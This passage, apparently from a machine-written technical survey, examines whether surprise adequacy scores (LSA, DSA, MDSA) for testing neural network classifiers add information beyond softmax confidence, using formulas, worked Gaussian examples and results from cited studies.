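# Whether activation novelty scores measure anything beyond model prediction uncertainty

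## What the two kinds of score compute

Activation novelty scores measure how far a neural network's internal activations on an input lie from its activations on the training data. The best-known family is surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) introduced in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* as an adequacy criterion, a rule for deciding whether a test set is good enough. Testers of ordinary programs have long used criteria such as the share of statements or branches that a test suite executes. These criteria work poorly for neural networks, whose behaviour comes from learned numerical weights rather than branches that a programmer wrote.

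The other difficulty is that somebody has to label each test input with the correct answer, even though the inputs themselves are often easy to collect. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, estimated that labelling one second of driving video for a network that assigns every pixel to a class would cost roughly 300 to 600 US dollars. Testers therefore want a score that needs no labels and ranks the probable errors first.

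A classifier's output already provides a confidence score with almost no extra computation. If novelty scores only repeat that information and take more computation, there is little reason to use them. Researchers still use both kinds. *ADEPT* (2026), a framework that puts many test-adequacy metrics behind one interface, includes two surprise scores and a separate metric for decision boundaries. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compares three surprise scores with four confidence scores on language models that classify source code.

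### From input to prediction

A classifier assigns an input, say a photograph, to one of several classes. The computation runs through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation. From the activations in the last hidden layer (also known as the penultimate layer) the network computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits z into positive numbers p that add up to 1:

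pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For example, logits of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2 become roughly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model predicts the class with the largest value. A decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the top two classes tie, so the prediction differs on either side of it.

The formula does not guarantee that pᵢ is the probability that the input belongs to class i, although people often read it that way. A network that outputs 0.99 may be right more or less often than 99 times in 100. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctored picture that looks like an ostrich to people but that a network can classify as a panda with 99% confidence. Cases like this are much of the reason researchers look at the activations behind the output.

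### LSA, DSA and MDSA

An activation trace, written a(x), is the vector of activation values that an input x produces in a chosen set of neurons, usually one layer. If the layer has 100 neurons, every input becomes a point in a 100-dimensional space, and the training set becomes a cloud of points. The surprise scores all measure how far a new point lies from that cloud, but they use different definitions of distance.

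Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) takes it to mean "where training traces are sparse". It places a small bell-shaped bump K on the trace of each of the n training inputs t and averages the heights of the bumps at the new point, a method known as kernel density estimation. The score is the negative logarithm of the result:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(a(x) − a(tᵢ))

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

Rarer traces have a lower density and a higher LSA. A density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1, so LSA can be negative. The calculation becomes slow and numerically unstable when traces are long. Kim and colleagues leave out neurons whose activation hardly varies over the training set.

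Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) works with individual neighbours. Let r be the training input with the nearest trace to a(x) among those that the network puts in the class it predicts for x. Let s be the training input with the nearest trace to a(r) among those that the network puts in any other class. Then

DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(r)‖ / ‖a(r) − a(s)‖

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. If the new trace lies 2 units from a(r), and a(r) lies 8 units from a(s), DSA is 0.25; at 6 units from a(r) it would be 0.75. The denominator starts from r and not from x, which is easy to get wrong. Asgari and colleagues measure it from x, and this gives a different score under the same name: for a trace midway between a(r) and a(s), with no others nearby, the original formula yields 0.5 and theirs yields 1.

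Mahalanobis-distance surprise adequacy (MDSA) came two years later, in the driving study by Kim and colleagues. It replaces the whole cloud by its mean μ and its covariance matrix S, which records how widely the training traces spread in each direction:

MDSA(x) = √[(a(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a(x) − μ)]

Suppose the traces have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 4 along another, with no correlation between them. A new trace 4 units from the mean scores 4 if it lies along the narrow axis and only 1 if it lies along the wide one. The change from LSA to MDSA was for speed. LSA has to compare each new trace with every stored one, while MDSA needs only μ and the inverse of S, which the tester computes once. MDSA is also cruder, because a mean and a covariance matrix describe one ellipsoid and the traces of a class may form several clumps. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network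 Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) also tests multimodal variants, which fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions or split the traces into clusters first.

For classifiers, testers normally compute LSA and MDSA per class, using only the training traces that belong to the predicted class, because a picture can be unusual for a cat without being unusual among the training pictures as a whole. DSA is defined in terms of classes, so it works only for classification. LSA and MDSA also apply to regression, such as predicting a car's steering angle.

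There is no settled rule for choosing which layer to score. Kim and colleagues define a trace over any set of neurons, but they found LSA over all neurons infeasible to compute. The last hidden layer is a common choice, and *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it. The network computes its logits from that layer, so a novelty score taken there and a confidence score start from the same vector.

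### Surprise coverage

The three scores rate single inputs. Building on them, Kim and colleagues claimed that a good test input should be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising compared to training data". Very familiar inputs are unlikely to expose an error, and very strange ones may be irrelevant, as a traffic sign would be for a classifier of animal photographs. On this view, a good test set spreads its inputs over the range in between.

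Surprise coverage measures the spread. The tester picks an upper bound U, cuts the range from 0 to U into n buckets of equal width, and counts how many of them the test set X fills:

SC(X) = (number of buckets that contain SA(x) for at least one x in X) / n

Here SA is any of the surprise scores, and bucket i holds the values above U(i − 1)/n and up to U·i/n. With ten buckets and U = 2, for example, five inputs might have DSA values of 0.10, 0.15, 0.90, 1.30 and 2.60. The first two values share a bucket, the next two fall in separate buckets, and the last is above the bound and is not counted. Three of the ten buckets are occupied, so coverage is 30%.

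The bound is necessary because surprise has no maximum, but it has no natural value, so Kim and colleagues set it by hand. With 1,000 buckets, they used an upper bound for LSA of 2,000 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 100 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. For DSA they used 2 on both. The journal version, *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023), adds a lower bound, presumably because LSA can be negative, and sets it at −180 for MNIST. It also raises the upper bound for CIFAR-10 to 400, on a different layer. Weiss and Tonella instead take the upper bound from the surprise values observed in the test data. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the layer and bounds used.

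### Confidence scores

A confidence score uses the softmax output and nothing else. Four versions are common. Sort the softmax values so that p₁ is the largest and p₂ the runner-up, and write each score so that it rises as confidence falls:

| Score | Formula | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 1 − p₁ | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Margin | 1 − (p₁ − p₂) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
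| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Gini impurity | 1 − Σ pᵢ² | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The Gini score comes from *DeepGini* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2019), a method for deciding which test inputs to label first. The score is the probability that two classes drawn independently from the softmax distribution differ. For softmax values of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the draws agree with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so the score is 0.54.

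All four scores rate (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) as the safest of the three outputs, but they disagree about the tie in the last column. Maximum probability and margin rank it as the riskiest, while entropy and Gini rank it as less risky than (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) because its probability is split between only two classes. So "low confidence" is not quite a single quantity either, though Weiss and Tonella found that in practice the simpler scores perform about as well as Gini.

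Monte Carlo dropout is a related method that takes more compute. It runs the same input through the network many times, each time with a different random set of neurons switched off, and uses the disagreement among the outputs as the uncertainty. *TopoMap* (2025) points out that it works for regression as well as classification.

Novelty scores take much longer to compute than uncertainty scores. On MNIST, Weiss and Tonella needed less than 2 seconds to rank a test set by Gini, about 60 seconds by per-class MDSA and more than 17 minutes by DSA. Faster code narrows such gaps, but a novelty score still has to be useful enough to justify the extra computation.

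### AUROC and APFD

Researchers mostly judge these scores by how well they rank inputs. One of the two common measures is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, a network might get two test inputs wrong (the positive cases), with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right, with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right input, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

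Many experiments on surprise adequacy use adversarial or out-of-distribution inputs, rather than misclassified ones, as the positive cases, so a high AUROC there is not direct evidence that the score detects misclassification. The AUROC can also depend heavily on set-up. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) notes that using a different layer of the same network can lower the AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution inputs from 0.99 to 0.82.

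APFD, the average percentage of faults detected, measures how early an ordering brings up the errors. For N inputs with M errors among them,

APFD = 1 − (sum of the positions of the errors) / (N × M) + 1/(2N)

Sorted by score, the five inputs above have their errors in positions 1 and 3, so APFD is 1 − 4/10 + 1/10 = 0.70. A random order gives about 0.5. A perfect order gives only 0.80 here, because two errors cannot both come first. The maximum is always one minus half the error rate, which makes raw APFD values hard to compare across test sets. For instance, Li and colleagues use the raw formula on a CIFAR-10 network with 80.3% accuracy, where no method could score above about 0.90. Feng and colleagues rescale the result so that the worst possible order gets 0 and the best gets 1. Rescaling turns the 0.70 into 0.83, which matches the AUROC because rescaled APFD and AUROC for errors are always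 equal when no scores tie.

### Four things a novelty score might track

The literature describes surprise adequacy in several ways that are not equivalent. Kim and colleagues wrote that DSA gives a sense of how close an input is to a class boundary, that networks are more error-prone on unfamiliar inputs, and that adversarial examples should be more surprising than ordinary ones. Their 2023 journal version refers to an input's degree of "out-of-distribution-ness". *MetaSel* (2025), a method for selecting test inputs, assigns closeness to the boundary to DSA and unfamiliarity to LSA. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) equates the two, counting an input as surprising when its trace lies away from the training distribution, "specifically, near the decision boundary".

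Li and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, which is competition between classes, from atypicality, which is a lack of similar training examples, whether or not any classes compete. They illustrate the difference on a toy dataset of two crescent-shaped classes. A measure of ambiguity flags the errors near the boundary but gives low uncertainty to points far outside both crescents, and a measure of atypicality does the reverse. Actual scores are harder to classify. Li and colleagues put the margin under ambiguity and maximum probability under atypicality, although both are functions of the same softmax vector and usually rise and fall together. They also build an ambiguity score from activation traces, so a score can use a network's internal activations without measuring atypicality.

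If a novelty score for a handwritten-digit classifier tracks closeness to a decision boundary, it should be high for a sloppy 4 that could pass for a 9, even when the training set contains many such 4s. It should be low for a photograph of a shoe that the network confidently labels 8.

If the score instead tracks out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs from a different source or process than the training data, the shoe should score high however confident the output is, and the sloppy 4 should score low as long as the training set contains similar images. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) warns that a method that detects out-of-distribution inputs well may not detect ambiguous ones well, or vice versa, and adds that test data with real ambiguity are scarce.

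An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often invisible to people, that an attacker computes to make the network err. A score that tracks such perturbations should separate altered images from their originals across different attack methods, but it need not be high for naturally odd digits. Good separation is limited evidence that the score measures more than uncertainty, because confidence scores can flag the altered images too. Weiss and Tonella argue that most attacks make the smallest change that flips the prediction, which typically leaves a rival class with a high softmax value.

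The novelty score may measure only low confidence. If so, ranking inputs from most to least novel should give nearly the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest confidence, and the shoe should get a low novelty score, like other inputs on which the network is confident. Among inputs with equal confidence, the more novel ones should be wrong no more often than the rest.

### Three questions about prediction

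Much of the disagreement over surprise adequacy comes from treating different questions as one. The easiest question is whether a novelty score predicts errors at all. Kim and colleagues addressed it by showing that accuracy falls as a test set includes more surprising images. This result is compatible with all four readings above, including the deflationary one.

Whether novelty predicts errors better than confidence does is a separate question, and answering it requires comparing the two on the same network and inputs. Byun and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind, using softmax entropy, Monte Carlo dropout and DSA.

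Novelty can predict errors less well than confidence and still carry information that confidence lacks. Suppose a model gets ten of 100 test inputs wrong. The ten least confident predictions include eight of the errors, and the ten most novel inputs include only four. If those four are all among the eight, a tester who has already labelled the ten least confident inputs finds no further errors by labelling the ten most novel ones. If the four include the two errors that confidence missed, the tester finds both, so the weaker score is still useful. Conversely, a score that always rises and falls with the margin would have exactly the same AUROC as the margin and add no information to it.

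Testing whether a novelty score adds information beyond the model's confidence requires holding confidence fixed. One way is to group inputs by confidence and check whether, within each group, the model is wrong more often on inputs with higher novelty scores. Another is to fit a second model that predicts these errors from confidence alone, then add the novelty score as a predictor and check whether the predictions improve on held-out inputs.

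## What the formulas imply about overlap with softmax confidence

The formulas partly answer, without any experiment, whether a novelty score adds information to softmax confidence. When both are computed from the last hidden layer, the formulas show which inputs must have unusual values on both scores and which can stand out on only one.

### What the softmax output leaves out

The network computes its logits from the activation trace a of the last hidden layer as z = Wa + b, where W has one row of weights per class. The softmax output is therefore a function of the trace, so the trace contains at least as much information about a possible error as the softmax output does. Two inputs with the same confidence can still have very different traces.

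*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that information is lost both when the network computes logits and when it applies the softmax. A trace can move within the null space of the weights without changing any logit. The softmax then depends only on differences between logits, so 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2 give the same output as 12.0, 11.3 and 10.2. With 512 neurons and ten classes, the output depends on at most nine directions in activation space, and the trace can move in the other 503 without affecting confidence. The paper describes earlier work in which researchers altered images heavily while steering the change into the null space. The network still classified the altered images with high confidence, even though they looked like nothing in the training set.

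This is a good argument for looking at the trace, but a weaker one for any particular novelty score. LSA, DSA and MDSA each reduce the 512 numbers to one, which may discard the information in the nine directions that separate the classes.

*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) divides the trace differently. One part lies along the weight vector of the predicted class and fixes that class's logit. The paper describes the perpendicular remainder as everything the classifier discards, but with more than two classes the remainder still affects the other logits. Only the null space is strictly free of information about confidence. For example, if three weight vectors of length 1 are at 120 degrees to each other and the trace lies 3 units along the first, the predicted class has a probability of 0.98. Moving the trace 2 units at right angles to that vector leaves the predicted class's logit at 3 but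 raises another class's logit from −1.5 to about 0.2, and the probability falls to 0.94. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this effect and report a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40 between their confidence score and their score for the remainder.

### Distance shared by all classes cancels

A simple model makes the relationship exact. Suppose that the traces of each class c follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ_c, that all classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, and that class c makes up a share β_c of all inputs. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a trace to the class mean is

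d_c² = (a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c)

and the density of class c at the trace is proportional to exp(−d_c²/2). The constant in front is the same for every class because the covariance is the same. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of class c:

P(c | a) = β_c exp(−d_c²/2) / Σⱼ βⱼ exp(−dⱼ²/2)

Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator leaves

P(c | a) = 1 / Σⱼ (βⱼ/β_c) exp((d_c² − dⱼ²)/2)

The distances now appear only as differences, so if a trace moves and its squared distance to every class mean grows by 100, none of the probabilities change.

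To see that this is an ordinary softmax, expand the square:

d_c² = aᵀΣ⁻¹a − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹a + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The term aᵀΣ⁻¹a is the same for all classes, so it cancels. The remaining terms have the form of a logit, linear in a with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c and bias log β_c − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c. MDSA keeps aᵀΣ⁻¹a because it uses the distance to the predicted class without subtracting the distance to any other class.

Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used this equivalence to motivate a Mahalanobis score for trained networks. Since Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier, they suggested that the traces in a trained softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. But other distributions also lead to a softmax, so a softmax classifier does not imply Gaussian traces. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance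 Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, consider the assumption of equal covariance implausible. A logit is an inner product, so the prediction depends largely on the direction of the trace, and the classes tend to spread out like rays from a centre. The Gaussian model is still useful for showing what can happen.

A score could also use the distances to all the classes. *MahaVar* (2026) reports that these distances together contain information that the smallest one alone does not contain. Some of that information may already be in the softmax output, though. In the Gaussian model, the softmax output and the class shares together determine every difference between squared distances, and therefore the variance of the squared distances across classes.

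### Four inputs

Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have means (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with a variance of 1 in each direction and no correlation. The squared terms cancel, leaving P(class 1) = 1/(1 + exp(−4x)), where x is the horizontal coordinate. The vertical coordinate has no effect on this probability.

| Input | Trace | Squared distance to class 1 | Squared distance to class 2 | Difference | P(class 1) |
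|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0.9997 |
| B | (0.1, 0) | 3.61 | 4.41 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| C | (2, 5) | 25 | 41 | 16 | 0.9997 |
| D | (6, 0) | 16 | 64 | 48 | about 1 |

B has the lowest softmax confidence, but C has the highest novelty score, followed by D, and the classifier assigns both to class 1 with near certainty. Lee and colleagues warned about inputs like these, noting that softmax confidence can be high for abnormal inputs far from the boundary. LSA gives the same ranking as MDSA here if it uses one training trace at each mean and a Gaussian kernel of unit width, because the negative log of the density is then half the squared distance plus a constant.

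The general rule for two classes is simple. Let g be the distance between the means, t the distance that a trace has moved from its own mean towards the rival's, and u its movement sideways. Then

squared novelty = t² + u²

log-odds of the predicted class = g²/2 − gt

Movement towards the rival raises novelty and lowers confidence. Sideways movement, as in C, raises novelty without changing confidence, and movement directly away from the rival, as in D, raises both.

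Low confidence implies high novelty only when the classes are well separated, and high novelty never implies low confidence. The classes tie at t = g/2, so an input on the boundary lies at least half the gap from both class means. If the means are ten standard deviations apart, every tied input is at least five standard deviations from both and will also get a high novelty score. In the example, the gap is only four standard deviations. The model is less confident about B than about roughly 99% of the inputs from these two classes, but about one in six traces of class 1 lies farther from the class mean than B does.

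### Many directions

Real layers have far more than two directions, and a Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from all of them. In a layer of 512 neurons that fits the Gaussian model, the squared distance from an ordinary input to its class mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32, so B's extra 3.61 would be too small to notice.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, demonstrated the problem with simulated Gaussian data. The mean of their out-of-distribution inputs differed from that of the familiar ones in only one direction. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 83%. Subtracting each input's squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set, ignoring classes, raised the AUROC to 100%.

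The subtraction can also remove useful information. In the four-input example, the Gaussian for both classes together has mean (0, 0), variance 5 horizontally and variance 1 vertically. The relative distances are −0.8 for A, 3.6 for B, −0.8 for C and 8.8 for D, so C now has the same score as A. Removing the shared distance helps when that distance is mostly noise, but for C it removes the only thing that distinguished it from a typical member of its class. Measurements are needed to determine which case is more common in trained networks.

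### When novelty can improve the prediction of errors

Suppose the Gaussian model holds exactly and the last layer fits it. Then the maximum softmax probability is the probability, given the entire trace, that the prediction is correct. No other number computed from the same trace can predict errors better. If C comes from one of the two classes, its prediction is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, the same rate as for A. Novelty and confidence rank the four inputs very differently, but novelty adds no information about errors. A low correlation between the two scores is therefore not evidence that novelty adds information.

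Novelty can become useful when some inputs come from a different source. Suppose 1% come from a source that spreads its traces evenly over a 20 by 20 square centred on the origin. Bayes' rule gives the probability that each input came from that source: 0.03% for A, 0.1% for B, 99% for C and 49% for D. If the source contains neither class, the model misclassifies every input from it, and a novelty score will find errors that the confidence score misses. The benefit depends on what is in the test set, so the same score could be useless on a standard test set but useful on data from the field.

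Novelty can also add information beyond softmax confidence when the classes have unequal covariances. Suppose class 2 spreads three times as widely as class 1 in every direction, with the means unchanged. The quadratic term no longer cancels, and the true probability of class 1 becomes 96% at A, 10% at D and 0.03% at C. Far from both means, the wider class is always more likely. A linear last layer cannot express this, because if its confidence in class 1 rises from the boundary to A, it keeps rising to D. Distance from class 1 would then predict errors among confident predictions, even with no foreign inputs. It is hard to say from theory how much this happens in practice, since training also shapes the earlier layers so that a linear last layer works well.

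### Two denominators for DSA

DSA was meant to be the score directly related to the decision boundary, and Kim and colleagues considered inputs near a boundary more valuable for testing. Their denominator is a distance measured from the reference trace r, the nearest training trace of the predicted class, rather than from the input. Weiss and colleagues use the same denominator and checked that their faster code produces the same results as the original.

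Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019), in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, compared surprise adequacy with measures of model uncertainty. Their April 2019 preprint prints a different denominator, the distance from the input itself to the nearest trace of another class. With one training trace at each class mean, the two formulas give:

| Input | Denominator measured from r | Denominator measured from the input |
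|---|---|---|
| A | 0/4 = 0 | 0/4 = 0 |
| B | 1.9/4 = 0.475 | 1.9/2.1 = 0.90 |
| C | 5/4 = 1.25 | 5/6.4 = 0.78 |
| D | 4/4 = 1 | 4/8 = 0.50 |

The original formula ranks B third, behind C and D. D has moved straight away from the boundary, but its DSA has gone up because the denominator stays at 4 wherever the input is. In this example, DSA is therefore the distance to r divided by 4. The preprint's version ranks B first.

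Ma and colleagues print the original denominator in a later version of their paper, dated November 2019. The earlier formula may have been only a misprint, and we can't tell from it which code they ran. Both versions also omit the negative logarithm from LSA, and without it LSA would be a density that falls as inputs become more novel. But Asgari and colleagues use the input-based denominator too, so the formula is worth checking before DSA results are compared across papers. A study that uses the input-based denominator is more likely to find that DSA behaves like a confidence score.

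The original DSA is informative about the class boundary only when it is low. If DSA is below 0.5, the input is closer to r than to any trace of another class. This follows from the triangle inequality, because every trace of another class is at least ‖a(r) − a(s)‖ from r, and so at least that distance minus ‖a(x) − a(r)‖ from the input. An input with low DSA is therefore safely on its own side of the boundary, at least by the standard of nearest neighbours. An input with high DSA may be near the boundary or far from all the traces.

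One training trace per class is also an extreme case. With dense training data, the reference trace changes from input to input, and the denominator shrinks near the boundary. For an input 0.1 from its reference trace, DSA is 0.025 if that trace lies in the middle of its class, 4 units from the nearest rival, and 0.5 if it lies 0.2 from a rival. So DSA can rise near the boundary on ordinary test data, but the rise reflects the position of a training trace, not the direction in which the input has moved. DSA also depends heavily on single traces. A stray training example at C would cut C's DSA from 1.25 to 0 if the network assigned that example to class 1. Weiss and colleagues give this sensitivity to noise as a reason to compute DSA from a cleaned sample of the training set.

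Even when both distances are measured from the input, the ratio depends on more than closeness to the class boundary. It is 1 on the boundary of a nearest-neighbour classifier, where the nearest trace of the predicted class and the nearest trace of any other class are equally far away. It also approaches 1 far away in any direction, because the gap between the classes becomes small compared with the distance to both. At (100, 0) it is 0.96, higher than for B.

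Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, had already studied nearly the inverse of this ratio. Their trust score divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class, optionally after removing training points in sparse regions. They proved that, when the classes are well behaved, a high trust score means the classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier (which always picks the most probable class), and a low score means it probably disagrees. As they explain, this does not guarantee that the score predicts misclassification, because even the optimal classifier makes many errors where classes overlap. The theorem offers some support for the input-based version of DSA, but it does not apply to the original, which can be high for inputs that any sensible classifier would put in the predicted class.

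If a tester wants closeness to the boundary, there is a more direct way to get it. For two classes with logits z₁ and z₂ and weight vectors w₁ and w₂, the distance from a trace in the last hidden layer to the boundary between them is

|z₁ − z₂| / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

For B this is 0.4/4 = 0.1, its horizontal distance from the line where the classes tie. The difference z₁ − z₂ is also the log of the ratio of the two softmax probabilities. Ma and colleagues argue that testing should concentrate on the boundaries because errors arise where classes lie close together, which would make a confidence score the natural choice. To the extent that DSA at the last hidden layer tracks the boundary, it repeats what the softmax provides. It can add information only through its response to inputs such as C and D.

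### Why confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs

Softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs fairly well in practice, even though the Gaussian example makes it look useless for this. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that it detects out-of-distribution images with an AUROC of 75% to 99%, and that methods designed for the purpose typically add only 1 to 5 points. They attribute this to training arranging the last hidden layer so that unfamiliar inputs tend to land near the decision boundaries.

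Part of the overlap comes from the geometry of the classes. Pearce and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the training loss is lowest when the weight vectors have equal length and point as far apart as possible, and each class forms a tight cluster far out along its own vector. For three classes the vectors are 120 degrees apart, and for K classes the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1). Trained networks come reasonably close to this arrangement, which leaves a large low-confidence region between the clusters where unfamiliar inputs can fall.

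One experiment tested whether the geometry matters by freezing the last layer of a small network in several arrangements and training the rest on three classes of MNIST digits. Every version classified about 99.5% of the test digits correctly, but only the evenly spread arrangement and an ordinary trainable last layer were good at detecting pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, which suggests that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how a network's confidence will respond to unfamiliar inputs.

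The geometry would not help if unfamiliar inputs landed in the clusters. Pearce and colleagues argue that deep networks act as filters for the features that distinguish the training classes. A picture of a shoe lacks most of the features of digits, so its activations tend to be weak or to occur in unusual combinations. They summarise the effect in a simplified formula:

maximum probability = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−m(1/(K − 1) + q)))

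Let m be the length of the trace and q the cosine of the angle between the trace and the closest weight vector. With ten classes, a long and well-aligned trace (m = 10, q = 0.9) gets a probability of 0.9996. Shortening it to m = 3 lowers the probability to 0.70, and also reducing q to 0.3 lowers it to 0.28. Short or badly aligned traces are also far from the class clusters, so their novelty is high. The overlap between the two scores on these inputs results from training and does not follow from the formulas alone.

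Another test used MNIST digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels. Pearce and colleagues fed a trained network more than 100 million random patterns and collected those with the highest confidence for each class. These patterns were noisy, but all had features resembling the training digits.

The mechanism fails for D, whose trace is exactly three times that of A. In networks with the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, multiplying an input by a large number multiplies the trace by roughly the same number and raises confidence. Two-dimensional illustrations of overconfident networks often rely on inputs like this. Pearce and colleagues think these illustrations are a misleading guide to image classifiers, because pixel values have a maximum and an unfamiliar picture is not just a brighter version of a familiar one.

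They also compared the regions where each score flags inputs as unfamiliar. A confidence score detects an unfamiliar input only if the input lies closer to a boundary than nearly all the training data, whereas a density score, which is a novelty score much like LSA, detects any input outside the training clusters. The density score can therefore usually detect the inputs that the confidence score detects, but not the other way round. B is an exception because the two classes in the example are so close together.

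This let them examine why softmax confidence fails. They trained ResNet18 image classifiers on each of five datasets and used the other four as out-of-distribution data. The average AUROC was 88.4% for softmax entropy and 92.6% for density. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to unfamiliar inputs in high-confidence regions, as with C and D, and to overlapping training classes, which give some familiar inputs low confidence too. The gain ranged from 2.0 points for the network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, to 9.7 points for the one trained on Fashion-MNIST.

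They attributed the remaining 7.4 points to feature overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same traces, so no score computed from that layer can separate them. This estimate depends on their density model being accurate, because any flaw in the model would also add to the 7.4 points. They tuned the model at length and found that a mixture of Gaussians worked better than kernel density estimation, the method behind LSA.

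*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. The network had no reason to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so their features overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. Confidence scores have the same limitation because the logits are computed from those features. The paper concludes that distance measures whether features are far from those seen in training, that confidence measures whether the network is unsure which label to assign, and that neither detects whether an input comes from a different source.

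Feature overlap also depends on how the network learned its features. When Pearce and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained it further on five smaller datasets, average AUROC rose to 99.5% for entropy and 100.0% for density. Both scores detected nearly everything, so novelty could add almost nothing to confidence. However, all these tests drew their unfamiliar inputs from unrelated datasets, and the training classes had little real ambiguity. Pearce and colleagues caution that confidence may do worse on other kinds of unfamiliar data, and their results do not cover adversarial examples.

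## Experiments on which part of the activation space carries the signal

The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over all the directions in a layer, so researchers can compute it for only some of them. If a novelty score still works on directions that the classifier barely uses, it must be measuring something other than confidence. Several groups have run versions of this test, though nearly always to detect out-of-distribution inputs rather than to predict errors on ordinary ones.

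### Nine directions and the other 503

Kamoi and Kobayashi used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with 512 neurons in its last hidden layer. Their out-of-distribution inputs came from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They started with principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in activation space and sorts them by how widely the training traces spread along each one. In these coordinates the squared distance is

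d² = Σᵢ yᵢ² / λᵢ

where yᵢ is the trace's position along direction i, relative to the mean, and λᵢ is the variance of the training traces in that direction. Because of the division by λᵢ, even a small shift counts for a lot in a direction where the training traces hardly vary.

To find out where the information about classes lies, they trained a simple linear classifier on different sets of directions. With the first nine it reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. With directions 10 to 512 it reached only 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%. The detection results looked very different:

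| Score | AUROC for SVHN |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, all 512 directions | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis distance, directions 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
| Mahalanobis distance, directions 1 to 9 | 88.09% |
| Euclidean (straight-line) distance from the mean | 89.33% |

The near tie between the first two rows is weaker evidence than it looks. For a familiar trace, each direction adds 1 to d² on average, so the last 503 directions supply about 98% of the total and the two scores are nearly equal. The last 503 directions' success at detecting house numbers on their own is more informative, because they are nearly useless for telling the classes apart. The first nine still reach 88%, so the house numbers also look unusual in the directions that matter for classification.

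The two experiments used slightly different sets of nine directions. For the Mahalanobis rows in the table, Kamoi and Kobayashi subtracted the nearest class mean before finding the directions, but they did not do this for the accuracy test. They also ran a version that found the directions the same way as the accuracy test, and directions 10 to 512 then gave 93.94%.

That version ignores class labels. It fits one Gaussian to the whole training set and measures the distance from the overall mean. With all 512 directions, it scored 93.92%, the same as the per-class distance. In a larger comparison that combined distances from several layers, it scored within one percentage point of the per-class version for all 18 pairings of a trained network with an out-of-distribution dataset. Lee and colleagues had motivated the distance as a measure of how well an input fits its predicted class, and these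 results are hard to reconcile with that explanation.

This result also seems to conflict with the advice of Ren and colleagues, who subtract the same label-free distance because they regard it as noise. The inputs may explain the difference. House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, and for them the shared distance seems to be most of the signal. It may be mostly noise for unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data.

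### Adding a softmax-based detector

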